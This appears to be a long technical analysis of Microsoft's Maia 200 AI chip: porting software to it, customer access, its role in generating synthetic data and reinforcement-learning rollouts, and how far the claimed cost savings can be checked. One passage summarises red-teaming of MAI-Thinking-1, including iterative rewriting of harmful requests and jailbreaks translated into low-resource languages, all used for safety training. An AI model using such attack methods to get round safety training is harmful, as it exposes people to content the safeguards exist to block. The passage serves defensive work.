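| Part of the software | On Nvidia GPUs | On Maia 200 | Work for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model script | PyTorch | PyTorch | Small changes if all the kernels exist |
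| Common operations | cuBLAS and similar libraries | Maia kernel library | Little |
| Custom kernels in Triton | Triton compiler for GPUs | Triton compiler for Maia | Recompile, test and usually retune |
| Custom kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's own programming system | CUDA compiler | Triton or NPL | Rewrite |
| Traffic between chips | Nvidia's NCCL library | Microsoft's MCCL library | Choose a new way to divide the model |
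| Weights | Often 8 or 16 bits | FP8 or FP4 for full speed | Convert and test for accuracy |

Triton saves the most work for companies that have already used it. The programmer describes what to do with a block of numbers, and the compiler turns that description into instructions for the chip. The same source code can therefore produce a kernel for a GPU or for Maia 200, but code that gives the right answer on both may still be slow on one.

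Block size can limit how fast a kernel runs on Maia 200. Suppose a kernel multiplies two large FP8 matrices by computing the result in square blocks, and reads the inputs for each block from HBM. If a block is 128 numbers wide, the chip does 128 operations for every byte it reads. Maia 200 needs roughly 700 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy, so this kernel would run at less than a fifth of the chip's peak speed. With blocks 1,024 numbers wide, reading from memory would no longer be the limit. But larger blocks need more on-chip memory, so the best size depends on how much of it the chip has and what else has to fit there.

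NPL lets programmers decide what goes into which on-chip memory, when it moves and which units work at the same time. A compiler can make some of these choices, but Dighe and Levin recommend NPL for getting close to peak speed.

Attention is one example. A good attention kernel keeps as much as possible of its inputs and partial results in the small memories next to the arithmetic units, and someone has to work out what fits there on Maia 200. That can change with prompt length and number format, so one model may need several versions of the same kernel.

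Developers face a further obstacle if their models aren't written in PyTorch. The European press release says the kit supports "common AI frameworks", but PyTorch is the only one Microsoft names in its descriptions of the kit. A commenter on Dighe and Levin's post asked for PJRT, an interface that would help with models written in JAX, Google's alternative to PyTorch. Without something like it, a developer would probably have to rewrite a JAX model in PyTorch first.

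To offer a service once the port is finished, the company also needs software that collects requests into batches, manages the key-value caches and restarts failed machines. Dighe and Levin refer to a "Maia inference stack" but don't describe how much of this an outside developer would get.

### Working without the chip

The simulator imitates Maia 200 on ordinary computers. A developer can use it to check that a kernel gives the right answer and to estimate how long it would take to run on the chip. Such simulators are usually far slower than the real chip, so they suit single kernels and small models, and would be impractical for testing how a trillion-parameter model behaves with 256 users.

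Microsoft says the simulator and the cost calculator help developers make their code more efficient early on. It has not explained which costs the calculator covers. An outside developer could use the calculator to compare two versions of a program, but not to predict a bill, because there is no public price for a Maia 200 machine.

In its launch post, Microsoft invited developers, AI startups and academics to sign up for the preview. ITPro's *Microsoft unveils Maia 200 accelerator, claiming better performance per dollar* also lists frontier AI labs, which build the most advanced models, and contributors to open-source software. Microsoft does not appear to have widened the preview since, and it is unclear how many of those who signed up got access.

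Amazon's cloud business, AWS, is further along with its own chip, Trainium. In April 2026, AWS (2026) moved its low-level programming interface from beta to stable and added a simulator that runs on ordinary processors. In November, AWS (2026) released a preview of software for serving large models, including open ones such as Kimi K3 and Qwen3. Customers can rent the Trainium machines that run this software, so a developer can go from the simulator to the real chip.

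### No Maia 200 machines for rent

Microsoft does not appear to rent out Maia 200 machines through Azure. According to a mid-2026 news report, *Anthropic and Microsoft explore AI chip partnership amid compute crunch*, Microsoft had deployed the chip in its data centers but not yet offered it through Azure. In October, Peddie noted that Microsoft's announcement of Maia 300 named no outside customers.

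In *Ignite 2026*, Kishan (2026) writes that customers can rent machines with Cobalt 200, Microsoft's other in-house processor, in 14 regions, and names five of those customers, including OpenAI, Databricks and Snowflake. The same post, from 20 November, introduces Maia 300 with performance claims but gives no machine type, region or customer for it.

Microsoft could still have a private arrangement with a customer. Large AI companies often negotiate directly for computing power, and such a deal would not need a public price list.

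### The talks with Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the only outside company that press reports link to Maia 200 by name. In May 2026, the technology news site The Information reported that Anthropic was talking with Microsoft about using Maia 200 servers. The talks were at an early stage, according to Techzine's *Anthropic wants to run Claude models on Microsoft's Maia chip*.

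Hill writes in *Microsoft is in talks to make Anthropic its first external Maia 200 customer* that CNBC confirmed the talks. Under the arrangement Hill describes, Anthropic would rent Azure servers with the chips and use them to answer Claude's users. Hill calls this the first time the chip would leave Microsoft's data centers, but rented Azure servers would normally stay where they are, and the change would be in who runs software on them.

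Neither company answered CNBC's request for comment, according to Quartz (2026). Quartz also lists agreements that Anthropic had already made:

- In November 2025, Anthropic pledged to spend $30 billion on Azure, and Microsoft announced a $5 billion investment in Anthropic.
- In April 2026, Anthropic agreed to use Amazon's Trainium chips in a ten-year arrangement worth more than $100 billion.
- Anthropic will pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power through May 2029.

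Anthropic had also announced plans to use Google's chips. None of these commitments is an order for Maia 200, and Anthropic could spend the whole $30 billion on Azure machines with Nvidia GPUs.

The talks don't seem to have produced a signed deal. In August, the French report *Microsoft s'apprête à intensifier ses efforts dans les puces d'IA Maia* described Microsoft as still trying to win over large cloud customers such as Anthropic, by then apparently for Maia 300. No agreement has been reported since. The two sides may still be negotiating, may have moved on to the newer chip or may have given up.

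Techzine also mentions that Microsoft saved money by using Maia 200 for Copilot tools that support both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. This doesn't mean Claude was running on the chip, because a tool can send some requests to an OpenAI model on Maia 200 and others to Claude on different hardware.

Anthropic would be a good first customer in one respect, because it already works with Nvidia's, Amazon's and Google's chips and so has engineers who know how to adapt a model to new hardware. If they adapted one to Maia 200, Microsoft would have evidence that its software development kit works for people who didn't design the chip.

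### Which customers would benefit

In *Maia 200 Aims to Lower AI Inference Costs*, DeMichillie (2026), an analyst at Directions on Microsoft, considers the chip most useful for customers that run their own custom models. DeMichillie writes that chips like this are slower than Nvidia's best GPUs but typically offer much better performance for the price. Customers with their own models could benefit from that directly, but they would need access to Maia 200 machines, which they are still waiting for.

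Outside developers would also have to run a model at large scale to recover the cost of moving it to Maia 200. If Maia 200 really delivers 30% more output per dollar, the same output costs 23% less. If moving a model takes $1 million worth of engineers' time, a company would have to already be spending about $4.3 million a year on inference to earn that back within a year, even if Microsoft passed on the full saving. A startup with a small inference bill would do better to stay on GPUs, unless its model runs well on Maia 200 with little more than the PyTorch support and ready-made kernels.

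Foundry customers don't need engineers to benefit from Maia 200, but any savings depend on the prices Microsoft sets. They could also benefit if the chip freed up GPUs or made a popular model easier to get at busy times.

Maia 300 complicates the decision to write kernels for Maia 200 now. According to Peddie, the newer chip's memory is no longer uniform, and software can place data near the chiplet that uses it. PyTorch scripts and Triton kernels should carry over fairly easily, but NPL code that places every block of data by hand for Maia 200 would probably need retuning. Microsoft plans to start deploying Maia 300 in 2027, so a company that begins porting today might finish just as the newer chip becomes the better target.

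## Synthetic data and reinforcement learning for Microsoft's own models

Microsoft also planned to use Maia 200 to build new models, writing in its January launch post that the Superintelligence team "will use" the chip for synthetic data generation and reinforcement learning. Synthetic data is training text that a model writes. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and training makes successful attempts more likely.

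Microsoft has since published a detailed account of how it built one of its own models, MAI-Thinking-1. It used Nvidia GPUs for the main training and to generate the text in the largest reinforcement learning job. It mentions Maia 200 as hardware for running the finished model. Microsoft may have used the chip for development work since then, but it has given no details.

### The Superintelligence team and its models

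Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, announced the team in November 2025. A month earlier, a new agreement with OpenAI had given Microsoft the right to pursue artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work) without OpenAI. The team's stated goal was "humanist superintelligence", which systems-analysis.ru's *MAI (Microsoft)* summarizes as advanced AI that stays subordinate to human purposes and avoids uncontrolled autonomy.

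Microsoft also has a commercial motive. According to Foley's *Microsoft 2.5* (2026), Ali Farhadi, who was leading the team by August 2026, described its long-term mission as self-sufficiency. Stan's *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (2026) reports that Microsoft had already started to replace OpenAI's and Anthropic's models with its own in some app features.

Microsoft AI released an early text model, MAI-1-preview, in August 2025, before the team existed. In June 2026 it launched seven models, including MAI-Thinking-1, which reasons at length before it answers, and the small coding model MAI-Code-1-Flash. By mid-October it also had newer models for speech, transcription and images. It released another seven models on 17 November, including two coding models, MAI Cyber 2 Flash for security work, and MAI Image 2.7. *Microsoft launches seven MAI models at Ignite 2026*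 (gen-ai.news, 2026) also lists MAI Realtime 1 and MAI Decision 1.1.

All the hardware that Microsoft has named for training these models comes from Nvidia. The figures in the table come from Dataconomy (2025), Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) and Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2*.

| Model or stage | Announced | Training hardware |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-1-preview | August 2025 | About 15,000 H100 GPUs and a cluster of GB200s |
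| MAI-Base-1, the basis of MAI-Thinking-1 | June 2026 | About 8,000 GB200 GPUs |
| Largest reinforcement learning job | June 2026 | 4,864 GB300 GPUs |
| MAI-Base-2 | October 2026 | 16,000 GB200 GPUs for 38 days |

Training MAI-Base-2 took 14.6 million GPU-hours, about 3.5 times as many as MAI-Base-1's main run on the same type of GPU. The MAI-Base-1 run lost 51 hours to failures and slowdowns, which was 10% of the total, so it lasted about 510 hours, or three weeks. That comes to around 4.2 million GPU-hours.

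It is unclear what hardware trained the November models.

### Why an inference chip is useful for building models

Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training. The computer compares the model's prediction for each token with the token that follows, then works backward through the model to calculate how to change every weight. This takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as running the model, and thousands of chips have to combine their results after every step. Microsoft gave Maia 200 a lighter network between chips than pre-training needs.

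Generating synthetic data is much simpler for the hardware, because the model reads a prompt and generates tokens, as it does when answering a Copilot user. The same is true of a rollout, one complete attempt at a task during reinforcement learning. The chips that generate the text don't have to be the ones that later train a model on it, so Microsoft could generate text on Maia 200 and keep its GPUs for training.

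### How a model produces training text

The process starts with seed material, such as encyclopedia articles, exam questions, pieces of code or a list of topics. Without seeds, a model asked a million times to "write a math problem" will produce many versions of the same few problems. Different seeds lead the model to different subjects.

Software then combines each seed with an instruction, which might be to turn an article into questions and answers, solve a problem step by step, or write a harder version of a problem. The model processes these prompts in large batches.

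Some of the output is wrong, empty or repetitive, so the next step is filtering. A program can check the answer to a math problem or run tests on code, but another model usually has to judge the quality of an essay or advice, which requires more inference. Software then removes duplicates. Exact copies are easy to find, but finding near-copies requires comparing word sequences or using a numerical measure of how similar the meanings are. The remaining text goes into the training mixture, often alongside human-written text.

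Microsoft used a process of this kind to make MAI-Thinking-1 safer. Independent testers had found that the model was vulnerable to an attack in which software keeps rewriting a harmful request until the model complies. In response, Microsoft AI generated realistic harmful scenarios, expanded them with templates for different kinds of attack, and refined the resulting prompts until they reliably made the current model fail, which showed where it needed more training. When testers found that the model refused requests in English but answered them in Yoruba, Burmese and other languages, the developers translated successful English attacks into those languages and trained the model on them too.

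For its tests, the company expanded about 2,500 seed scenarios into roughly 9,500 attack prompts. Across the main problem areas, attacks succeeded about 22% less often against the final version than against the version before these measures. Jailbreaks, prompts that try to get around a model's safety training, succeeded about 44% less often. Synthetic data was only one of several measures, so the whole improvement can't be attributed to it.

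### Where Microsoft avoids synthetic data

Microsoft's January plan emphasized synthetic data, but the company pre-trained MAI-Base-1 without any data generated by language models. The model's 30 trillion tokens came from human-written web pages, books, code, papers and news, and the developers tried to remove AI-generated text from the data. They argue that a model that imitates another model's output becomes harder to steer and less robust over long training. In *Building a hill-climbing machine*, Microsoft AI also emphasizes that its data is properly licensed.

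This rules out what could have been the largest job for Maia 200. Suppose Microsoft wanted a model to rewrite all 30 trillion tokens once. At the theoretical speeds for the trillion-weight model in the earlier examples, a full cluster of 6,144 chips could write 1.1 trillion tokens a day, but it would also have to read the originals, which would cut the output to about 600 billion. At that rate, the job would occupy the whole cluster for 50 days.

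Microsoft did use synthetic text later. It trained three specialist models with reinforcement learning: one for science and math, one for coding and using software tools, and one for helpfulness and safety. It then combined them by training a single model on solutions each specialist had generated. This technique is called self-distillation when the text comes from earlier versions of a company's own model.

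When filtering science and coding data, Microsoft AI kept several correct solutions to each problem and removed only those with badly broken reasoning. For helpfulness and safety, judge models and simple rules also scored the style and structure of the answers. Microsoft AI then trained the combined model on the selected material in four passes.

It is unclear whether MAI-Base-2 followed the same rule against synthetic data in pre-training. If it did, the team would still need only a fairly modest amount of such data.

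### Work that can wait

Training text can be delayed even longer than a meeting summary, so a tray generating it can always run with its memory full. In the trillion-weight example, each token then costs about a quarter as much as on a tray that has to meet the 20-millisecond target. Microsoft likewise prioritizes output per dollar in batch work.

Such jobs can also use spare capacity. Copilot needs enough chips for a busy weekday morning, and many of those chips are mostly idle at night or on weekends. The scheduling software could load the data-writing model on them when traffic drops and stop the job when users return. An interruption loses little work, because every finished document is already saved.

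Generating synthetic data is a sensible first job for a new chip because delays matter less. A fault that slows a tray for an hour would annoy thousands of Copilot users, but it would only delay a data job by an hour.

### Lost variety and copied errors

A model that learns mainly from model-written text tends to lose variety. Suppose a rare subject appears in one of every 10,000 human documents, and a model learns this frequency perfectly. If the model writes 10,000 documents, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the subject. If none does, the next model trained only on those documents may never learn about the subject, and neither will any model trained only on its output. Researchers call this loss of variety over several generations model collapse.

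Top-p sampling, which many services use, makes this worse. The model picks only from the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a set total. Microsoft set the total at 97% in most of its benchmark tests of MAI-Thinking-1, so at each step the model could not pick the tokens that shared the remaining 3%. This removes a lot of nonsense, but also some unusual words and ideas.

Keeping the original human text in the mixture is a simple defense. In the example, adding the 10,000 human documents back guarantees that the next model trains on the rare subject at least once. New seeds from human sources help for the same reason. Adding more copies of the synthetic text doesn't help, because they lack whatever the first model left out.

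When Microsoft combined its specialists, it collected science and coding solutions from several stages of each specialist's training, with more from the later stages. It had found that diverse solutions helped, and an earlier version may solve the same problem differently. The final round of reinforcement learning concentrated on safety and style, but the developers found they had to keep some science and coding tasks in the mixture. Without them, the model slowly got worse at complex reasoning.

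Errors can also pass from one model to the next. Suppose 20 of every 100 solutions are wrong, and a filter removes 90% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. Two of the remaining 78 are wrong, or 2.6%. But if the filter is a model that tends to make the same mistakes as the one that wrote the solutions, it might catch only 30% of the errors. Then 14 of the remaining 90 solutions would be wrong, or almost 16%.

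Filters are therefore most reliable for math and code, where a program can check the answer without relying on another model's judgment. Even then, a solution can reach the correct answer through faulty reasoning. Neither risk depends on the chip. Maia 200 can lower the cost of generating ten solutions and keeping the best one, but it would equally lower the cost of generating bad data.

### One task in reinforcement learning

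Microsoft AI describes its reinforcement learning software, called Rocket, in enough detail to follow one task through the system.

A controller picks a task, such as a math problem or a bug in a program. The current model first attempts it 16 times. Its attempts differ because the software picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. If almost all the attempts succeed or almost all fail, the software drops the task. Otherwise, the model attempts it another 128 times. Dropping a task early uses a ninth of the compute needed to run all 144 attempts.

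Each rollout can be long. The model works through a coding task in the same loop as a Copilot agent, running commands and reading the results, until it gives a final answer or reaches a time or step limit.

The next step is to score the attempts. For a math problem, the grader might give 1 point if the answer matches the known solution and 0 otherwise. Some tasks have no single right answer, so a judge model compares pairs of attempts, which is also inference work. Comparing every pair among 128 attempts would take 8,128 judgments, so the judge model presumably compares only a sample.

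The software then calculates how much better or worse each attempt was than the others. A common method subtracts the group's average from each attempt's score and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary. If 32 of 128 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets a value of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The software drops tasks where all 128 attempts succeed, because every value would be zero and the model would learn nothing.

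Finally, a separate group of chips, the learner, adjusts the weights to make the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely, in proportion to these values. The generating chips receive the new weights and continue with the next tasks.

Microsoft repeats this thousands of times. For a later coding model, it used several hundred thousand practice environments in GitHub Copilot, according to Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 1.1 Flash*. A model that attempted 200,000 tasks 144 times each and wrote 15,000 tokens per attempt would produce about 430 billion tokens.

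### Most of the chips generate text

In Microsoft's largest reinforcement learning job, 4,096 of the 4,864 GPUs generated rollouts and the other 768 updated the weights, so about five of every six GPUs were doing inference. Inference probably took a similar share of the computing time, because the two groups work simultaneously and Microsoft would have little reason to leave either idle for long. Microsoft AI gives five to one as the upper end of the ratio of inference GPUs to training GPUs, so smaller jobs need a smaller share for inference.

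The best argument for using Maia 200 here is that if it could take over the work of the 4,096 GPUs used for generation, Microsoft could use those GPUs to train something else. Replacing them chip for chip would take two-thirds of a maximum-size Maia 200 cluster.

The generating chips have different needs for different tasks. A math problem has a short prompt, but the model may write up to 128,000 tokens of reasoning, so memory for the key-value cache runs out first. In coding tasks, the prompts become very long while each new command is short. Microsoft keeps the caches between steps, so 97% to 98% of the prompt tokens are already stored. The 50-step programming agent in the Copilot section would reach about the same rate.

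Rollouts also tolerate unreliable hardware. With thousands of chips, some servers regularly crash, hang or slow down. Rocket stops sending work to a faulty server, restarts it and retries the lost requests elsewhere.

Slow generation is a bigger problem for reinforcement learning than for synthetic data generation, because the speed of each rollout matters as well as the total output. At a full tray's 31 milliseconds per token, a rollout of 128,000 tokens takes 66 minutes. If the generating chips and the learner took turns, thousands of chips would sit idle until the slowest rollouts finished. Microsoft therefore runs both continuously in its large jobs. By the time a long rollout finishes, the learner may have updated the weights several times, so the rollout reflects an older version of the model. The more outdated the rollout is, the less useful it is for training.

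### When the two groups compute different probabilities

The learner needs the probability that the model assigned to each token when generating it. It can recompute these probabilities by running the rollout through its own copy of the model, but the results will differ slightly from the generating chips' values even if the weights are identical, because the two groups of chips run different software and divide the model differently.

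Importance sampling is meant to correct for such differences. For each token, the learner divides its probability by the generator's. If the learner gives a token a probability of 0.52 and the generator gave it 0.50, the ratio is 1.04, and the token counts 4% more in the update. The correction also accounts for rollouts from older weights.

Small errors can overwhelm this correction in long texts because the ratios for each token are multiplied together. If each token's ratio were off by 0.1% in random directions, the ratio for a 10,000-token rollout would typically be off by about 10%, or by a factor of about 22,000 if all the errors went in the same direction. An error that large could let one rollout dominate the update and ruin the training. Developers often cap the ratios to prevent this, but a cap makes the correction less exact.

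It is better to keep the differences small in the first place. Microsoft AI took three measures.

- **Matching number formats.** Both groups use the same 16-bit format, bf16. The developers also tested lower-precision formats, which led to larger differences and less stable training.
- **Repeating the choice of experts.** MAI-Thinking-1 is a mixture of experts, with 512 experts in every second layer. For each token, the model picks eight of them per layer, or 312 in total. Because rounding differences can tip a near-tie between experts, the generator records its choices and the learner repeats them.
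- **Repeating the list of candidate tokens.** Top-p sampling excludes unlikely tokens and rescales the rest. Suppose the cutoff is 90% and the two most likely tokens have probabilities of 0.600 and 0.300. The generator keeps only those two, and the first one's probability rises to 0.67. If the learner computes 0.599 instead of 0.600, the two fall just short of 90%, so it has to add a third token with, say, 0.08. The first token's probability then rises only to 0.61. Using the generator's list on both sides avoids the jump.

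Microsoft needed these remedies even with Nvidia GPUs running both the generator and the learner. Maia 200 would add another source of differences, because its arithmetic units and routines differ from those of the GPUs that train the model. But the remedies don't depend on Nvidia hardware, because the learner needs only the generator's token probabilities, choice of experts and lists of candidates, all of which a program on Maia 200 could record.

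Rocket uses SGLang, an open-source program, to run the model for rollouts. To run rollouts on Maia 200, Microsoft would have to adapt SGLang to the chip or connect Rocket to the chip's own inference software. It does not appear to have announced either.

### What 16-bit numbers would cost on Maia 200

Microsoft made its reinforcement learning stable by using a 16-bit number format, which is a poor match for Maia 200. The chip reaches only about 1.3 petaFLOPS at 16-bit precision, and 16-bit numbers take up much more memory than FP4 numbers.

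MAI-Thinking-1 has 962 billion weights, which take up about 1,920 GB in 16 bits and need three Maia 200 trays. In FP4, they would fit on one tray with memory left over. The model's small cache offsets some of the memory the weights take up. Only 13 of its 78 layers attend to the whole text, while the others attend only to the last 512 tokens. A 128,000-token rollout therefore needs a cache of about 7 GB in 16 bits, compared with 43 GB for Llama 3 70B.

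| Twelve Maia 200 chips (three trays) | 16-bit weights | FP4 weights |
|---|---|---|
| Total memory | 2,592 GB | 2,592 GB |
| Memory for weights | 1,920 GB | 510 GB |
| Memory left for caches | 670 GB | 2,080 GB |
| Rollouts of 128,000 tokens at once | about 95 | about 300 |

The chips could therefore handle three times as many long rollouts with FP4 weights, but this would cause the larger differences that Microsoft was trying to avoid. The slow 16-bit arithmetic would matter less during decode, when the chips spend most of the time reading weights. This is because only one in 64 experts works on any given token, so each expert has few tokens to process even in a large batch. The slow arithmetic would matter more during prefill, but coding tasks would still run reasonably well as long as the caches hold 97% of their prompts.

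Microsoft could also train the model to work in a low-precision format from the start, so that the learner and Maia 200 use the same rounded weights. This would remove one cause of the mismatch, but it would differ from the recipe that Microsoft found stable for MAI-Thinking-1.

Synthetic data doesn't have this problem because the training software treats the finished text like any other text and doesn't use the probabilities that the generating chip computed. The text only has to be good enough to pass the filters, so Maia 200 can generate it in FP4 at full speed.

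### Sending new weights to the generating chips

Every few training steps, the learner has to send the updated model to all the generating chips. A full 16-bit copy of MAI-Thinking-1 is about 1.9 terabytes, and during the transfer, chips may sit idle or continue with outdated weights.

The two groups also divide the model differently, so a chip on one side may need pieces from several chips on the other. At the start of a job, Rocket works out which pieces each chip must send and where. Each learner chip then sends only what the receiving chips need, and the software converts number formats and rearranges the data along the way. Groups of servers can receive their copies in parallel. In an example from Microsoft AI, 36 servers split into four groups of nine.

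Since Rocket already handles different layouts and formats, sending weights from Nvidia GPUs to Maia 200 looks feasible. Connecting the two clusters could be harder, because Microsoft's training cluster uses InfiniBand, a type of network common in supercomputers, while Maia 200 uses Ethernet. The weights would have to pass through another network in between. Over a single link of 50 gigabytes per second, one copy would take about 38 seconds. The Maia 200 chips could then share that copy among themselves much faster.

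Microsoft did most of the training for MAI-Thinking-1 in Phoenix, and its second Maia 200 site is near the same city. Microsoft hasn't said why it chose the site, so this may be a coincidence. The short distance would make fast connections between the learner and Maia 200 cheaper to build. Distance alone would not rule out Iowa, because a delay of tens of milliseconds adds almost nothing to a 38-second transfer.

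### What Maia 200 has done for the team

The clearest evidence is from June 2026, when Microsoft AI reported that it had adapted MAI-Thinking-1 to Maia 200 and got over 40% more tokens from the same rack power than with Nvidia's GB200. *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), Microsoft AI's transcript of a conference keynote, gives the same gain as 1.4 times the performance per watt. Both figures are for running the model.

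The published comparison does not show that this advantage would hold for rollouts in 16 bits. If it did, moving text generation, which uses five-sixths of the power, to Maia 200 would reduce the total power for the same job by about a quarter.

Microsoft also says it developed the chip and the models together, and its European press release in January mentioned "tight co-development" with the MAI teams. Some features of MAI-Thinking-1 suit Maia 200. The model's small cache saves memory, and its 80 attention heads, the parallel units that compare tokens with one another, divide evenly among the four chips in a tray. But they would divide just as evenly among four GPUs, and the model's developers say the GPU systems were a key consideration in its design.

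Maia 200 had been running in Iowa for only about four months when Microsoft published the report, and in Arizona for less. The team could hardly have planned the training of MAI-Thinking-1 around a chip that was just arriving, so the use of GPUs for its rollouts is weak evidence of what hardware later models used.

In October, Reuters reported that the chip was already running Microsoft's in-house models, and Peddie wrote that it "supports MAI", the company's model team. The team could be using it to generate training data or rollouts, to test new models, which takes a lot of inference, or just to serve finished ones. Microsoft does not appear to have named any model trained on text generated on Maia 200.

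It is also unclear who was using the Maia 200 version of MAI-Thinking-1. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* presents the model as available through Foundry, but Foundry had not yet moved to Maia 200 in October. Foundry customers' requests therefore presumably went to GPUs, which would have left the Maia 200 version for use inside Microsoft.

For Microsoft's smaller models, Maia 200 has to compete with other cheap hardware, including GPUs the company bought years ago. Microsoft AI's *Hill-climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* describes how the company trained a version of MAI-Code-1-Flash further with reinforcement learning on spreadsheet tasks. The resulting model can run on Nvidia's H100 and the older A100, which Microsoft says lowers its costs significantly.

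## How far the claimed savings can be checked

Microsoft has published four main figures for the savings from its Maia chips. The company measured or projected all four itself, and it named the competing hardware for only one. The table converts each gain into a saving. For example, a system that produces 1.3 times as much output per dollar produces the same output for about 77% of the cost, a saving of about 23%.

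| Claim | Date | Compared with | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 200: 30% better performance per dollar | January 2026 | The latest hardware in Microsoft's fleet | 23% lower cost per unit of output |
| Maia 200: over 40% more tokens from the same rack power | June 2026 | Nvidia's GB200, running MAI-Thinking-1 | About 29% less energy per token |
| Maia 200: up to 1.7 times the tokens per watt | October 2026 | "Leading GPUs" | At most 41% less energy per token |
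| Maia 300: 40% more tokens per megawatt | October 2026, for systems due in 2027 | "Leading GPU-based systems" | 29% less energy per token |

### What 30% per dollar could include

In its launch post, Microsoft compared Maia 200 with "the latest generation hardware in our fleet today" but did not identify that hardware. It was most likely one of Nvidia's newest systems, the GB200 or GB300, though TechSpot's *Microsoft built a 750W AI chip to challenge Nvidia's dominance* and SiliconANGLE both took it to be Maia 100. The claimed 30% gain in performance per dollar would be a strong result against a current Nvidia system but modest progress over a chip from 2023. Dighe and Levin call Maia 200's performance per dollar the best of any inference system in Azure, which only makes sense if Microsoft compared it with GPUs too. ITPro reported in a headline that Microsoft claimed better performance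 per dollar than Amazon and Google, but the company had compared Maia 200 with their chips only on peak speed.

NAND Research labels the 30% figure "vendor-claimed". To check it, an outsider would need to know which models Microsoft ran. Maia 200 would suit a model that works well in FP4 and fits on one tray. It would be less suited to a model that needs 16-bit arithmetic, which is one of the chip's weak points.

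The outsider would also need a list of the costs. Nvidia's price covers its research and a large profit. Microsoft pays TSMC and the memory makers for each Maia chip, but it also pays its own designers, and their share of each chip's cost depends on how many chips it makes. If the design cost $1 billion, for example, it would add $10,000 to each of 100,000 chips but only $1,000 to each of a million. Microsoft could leave this cost out because it has already spent the money. That would be reasonable when deciding whether to build another rack, but not when judging whether the whole program has paid off.

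The savings also depend on how busy the chips are, because a chip that is busy half the time costs nearly twice as much per token as one that is always busy. Microsoft can use spare GPUs for training or rent them to customers, but it has fewer other uses for a spare Maia 200, a difference that a comparison at full load would not show.

Finally, the older hardware's performance keeps changing. On Microsoft's earnings call two days after the launch, Nadella reported a 50% increase in throughput for the OpenAI models behind Copilot. Copilot had not yet moved to Maia 200, so Microsoft must have achieved the increase on other hardware. If Microsoft measured its claimed 30% advantage against GPUs without this improvement, and none of the improvement carried over to Maia 200, the new chip would now be 13% behind. Some of it probably does carry over, and Microsoft may have used up-to-date figures.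 But improvements to existing systems can evidently be larger than the new chip's claimed advantage.

### Amazon's, Google's and Nvidia's chips

Microsoft's January comparison covered Amazon's Trainium 3 and Google's seventh-generation TPU (TPU v7), but no Nvidia chip. 3DTested compares Maia 200 and Trainium 3 with Nvidia's B300, the GPU in GB300 systems. The table adds Google's published figures for TPU v7. The last row gives the theoretical limit for the 70-billion-parameter model from the first section, with FP8 weights and a single conversation.

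| | Maia 200 | Trainium 3 | TPU v7 | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP4, petaFLOPS | 10.1 | 2.5 | None listed | 15 |
| FP8, petaFLOPS | 5.1 | 2.5 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 16-bit, petaFLOPS | 1.3 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| HBM | 216 GB | 144 GB | 192 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 7 TB/s | 4.9 TB/s | 7.4 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| Chip power | 750 W | Not listed | Not listed | 1,400 W |
| Decode limit, tokens per second | 100 | 70 | 106 | 114 |

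Microsoft claimed that Maia 200 has three times the FP4 speed of Trainium 3, and the table's figures give four times. However, Trainium 3 is no faster in FP4 than in FP8, so Maia 200 is only twice as fast if both chips use FP8. Maia 200 is only 10% faster than the TPU in FP8. Signal65 credits Maia 200 with more than twice the TPU's peak performance, but that is true only if Maia 200 uses FP4 and the TPU uses FP8.

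The differences are even smaller in decode, where memory bandwidth usually limits speed. Maia 200's bandwidth is 43% higher than Trainium 3's and slightly lower than the TPU's. Dighe and Levin themselves write that data movement often limits inference more than peak arithmetic does, and Signal65 warns that real performance and cost can't be judged from specifications alone.

Bandwidth figures can mislead too. Signal65's *Azure Maia 200 The Inference Efficiency Frontier Infographic* (2026) gives the chip's SRAM bandwidth as 80 TB/s, more than 11 times that of its HBM. But a large model's weights don't fit in the SRAM, so the SRAM's higher bandwidth doesn't raise the decode limit in the table.

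B300 beats Maia 200 on most lines of the table. It has 50% more FP4 speed, a third more memory and about twice the 16-bit speed, while the two are almost equal in FP8. But B300 uses nearly twice the power and almost certainly costs far more. Microsoft's case for Maia 200 therefore depends on output per watt and per dollar, which a table of peak speeds per chip doesn't show. Amazon's case for Trainium 3 depends on the same measures, since Amazon could install two Trainium 3 chips for every Maia 200 if Trainium 3 were cheap enough.

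When a model is spread over several chips, the bandwidth between the chips also matters. 3DTested lists 2.8 TB/s for Maia 200 and 1.8 TB/s for B300, counting both directions. But most of Maia 200's bandwidth goes to the other three chips in its tray, leaving 0.8 TB/s for the rest of the rack. A B300 can use its full 1.8 TB/s to exchange data with the other 71 GPUs in its rack. Maia 200 therefore has the advantage for models that fit on four chips, but not for models that need dozens.

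Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, is a tougher competitor. In January 2026, Nvidia announced a memory bandwidth of 22 TB/s for it, three times that of Maia 200 and more than the 18 TB/s of Maia 300. The first Rubin systems had reached Microsoft by October.

### Up to 1.7 times the tokens per watt

*Microsoft's Maia 300 AI Chip Aims To Make AI Cheaper And Faster* (Chiappetta, 2026) reports that the 1.7 figure applies to core AI features in Teams, Copilot and Cowork, measured against "leading GPUs". This suggests that Cowork had also run on Maia 200, at least in tests. Chiappetta also describes the chip's Copilot work as "limited". Microsoft may have started with the features that suit the chip best. If so, its results for those features would overstate the gain for others.

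ANI quotes the figure as "up to" 1.7 times, which means the best feature reached it. Suppose three features each produce a third of the tokens, and Maia 200 delivers 1.7, 1.2 and 1.0 times as many tokens per watt on them. The best one would use 41% less energy per token, but the three together would use 19% less. Microsoft hasn't published an average or a minimum.

The chips' specifications give some idea of whether 1.7 is plausible. The next table shows the peak speeds of Maia 200 and B300 divided by their power. The rack column uses 142 kilowatts for a GB300 rack and the rough estimate of 60 kilowatts for a Maia 200 rack, which includes the switches, host processors and other equipment.

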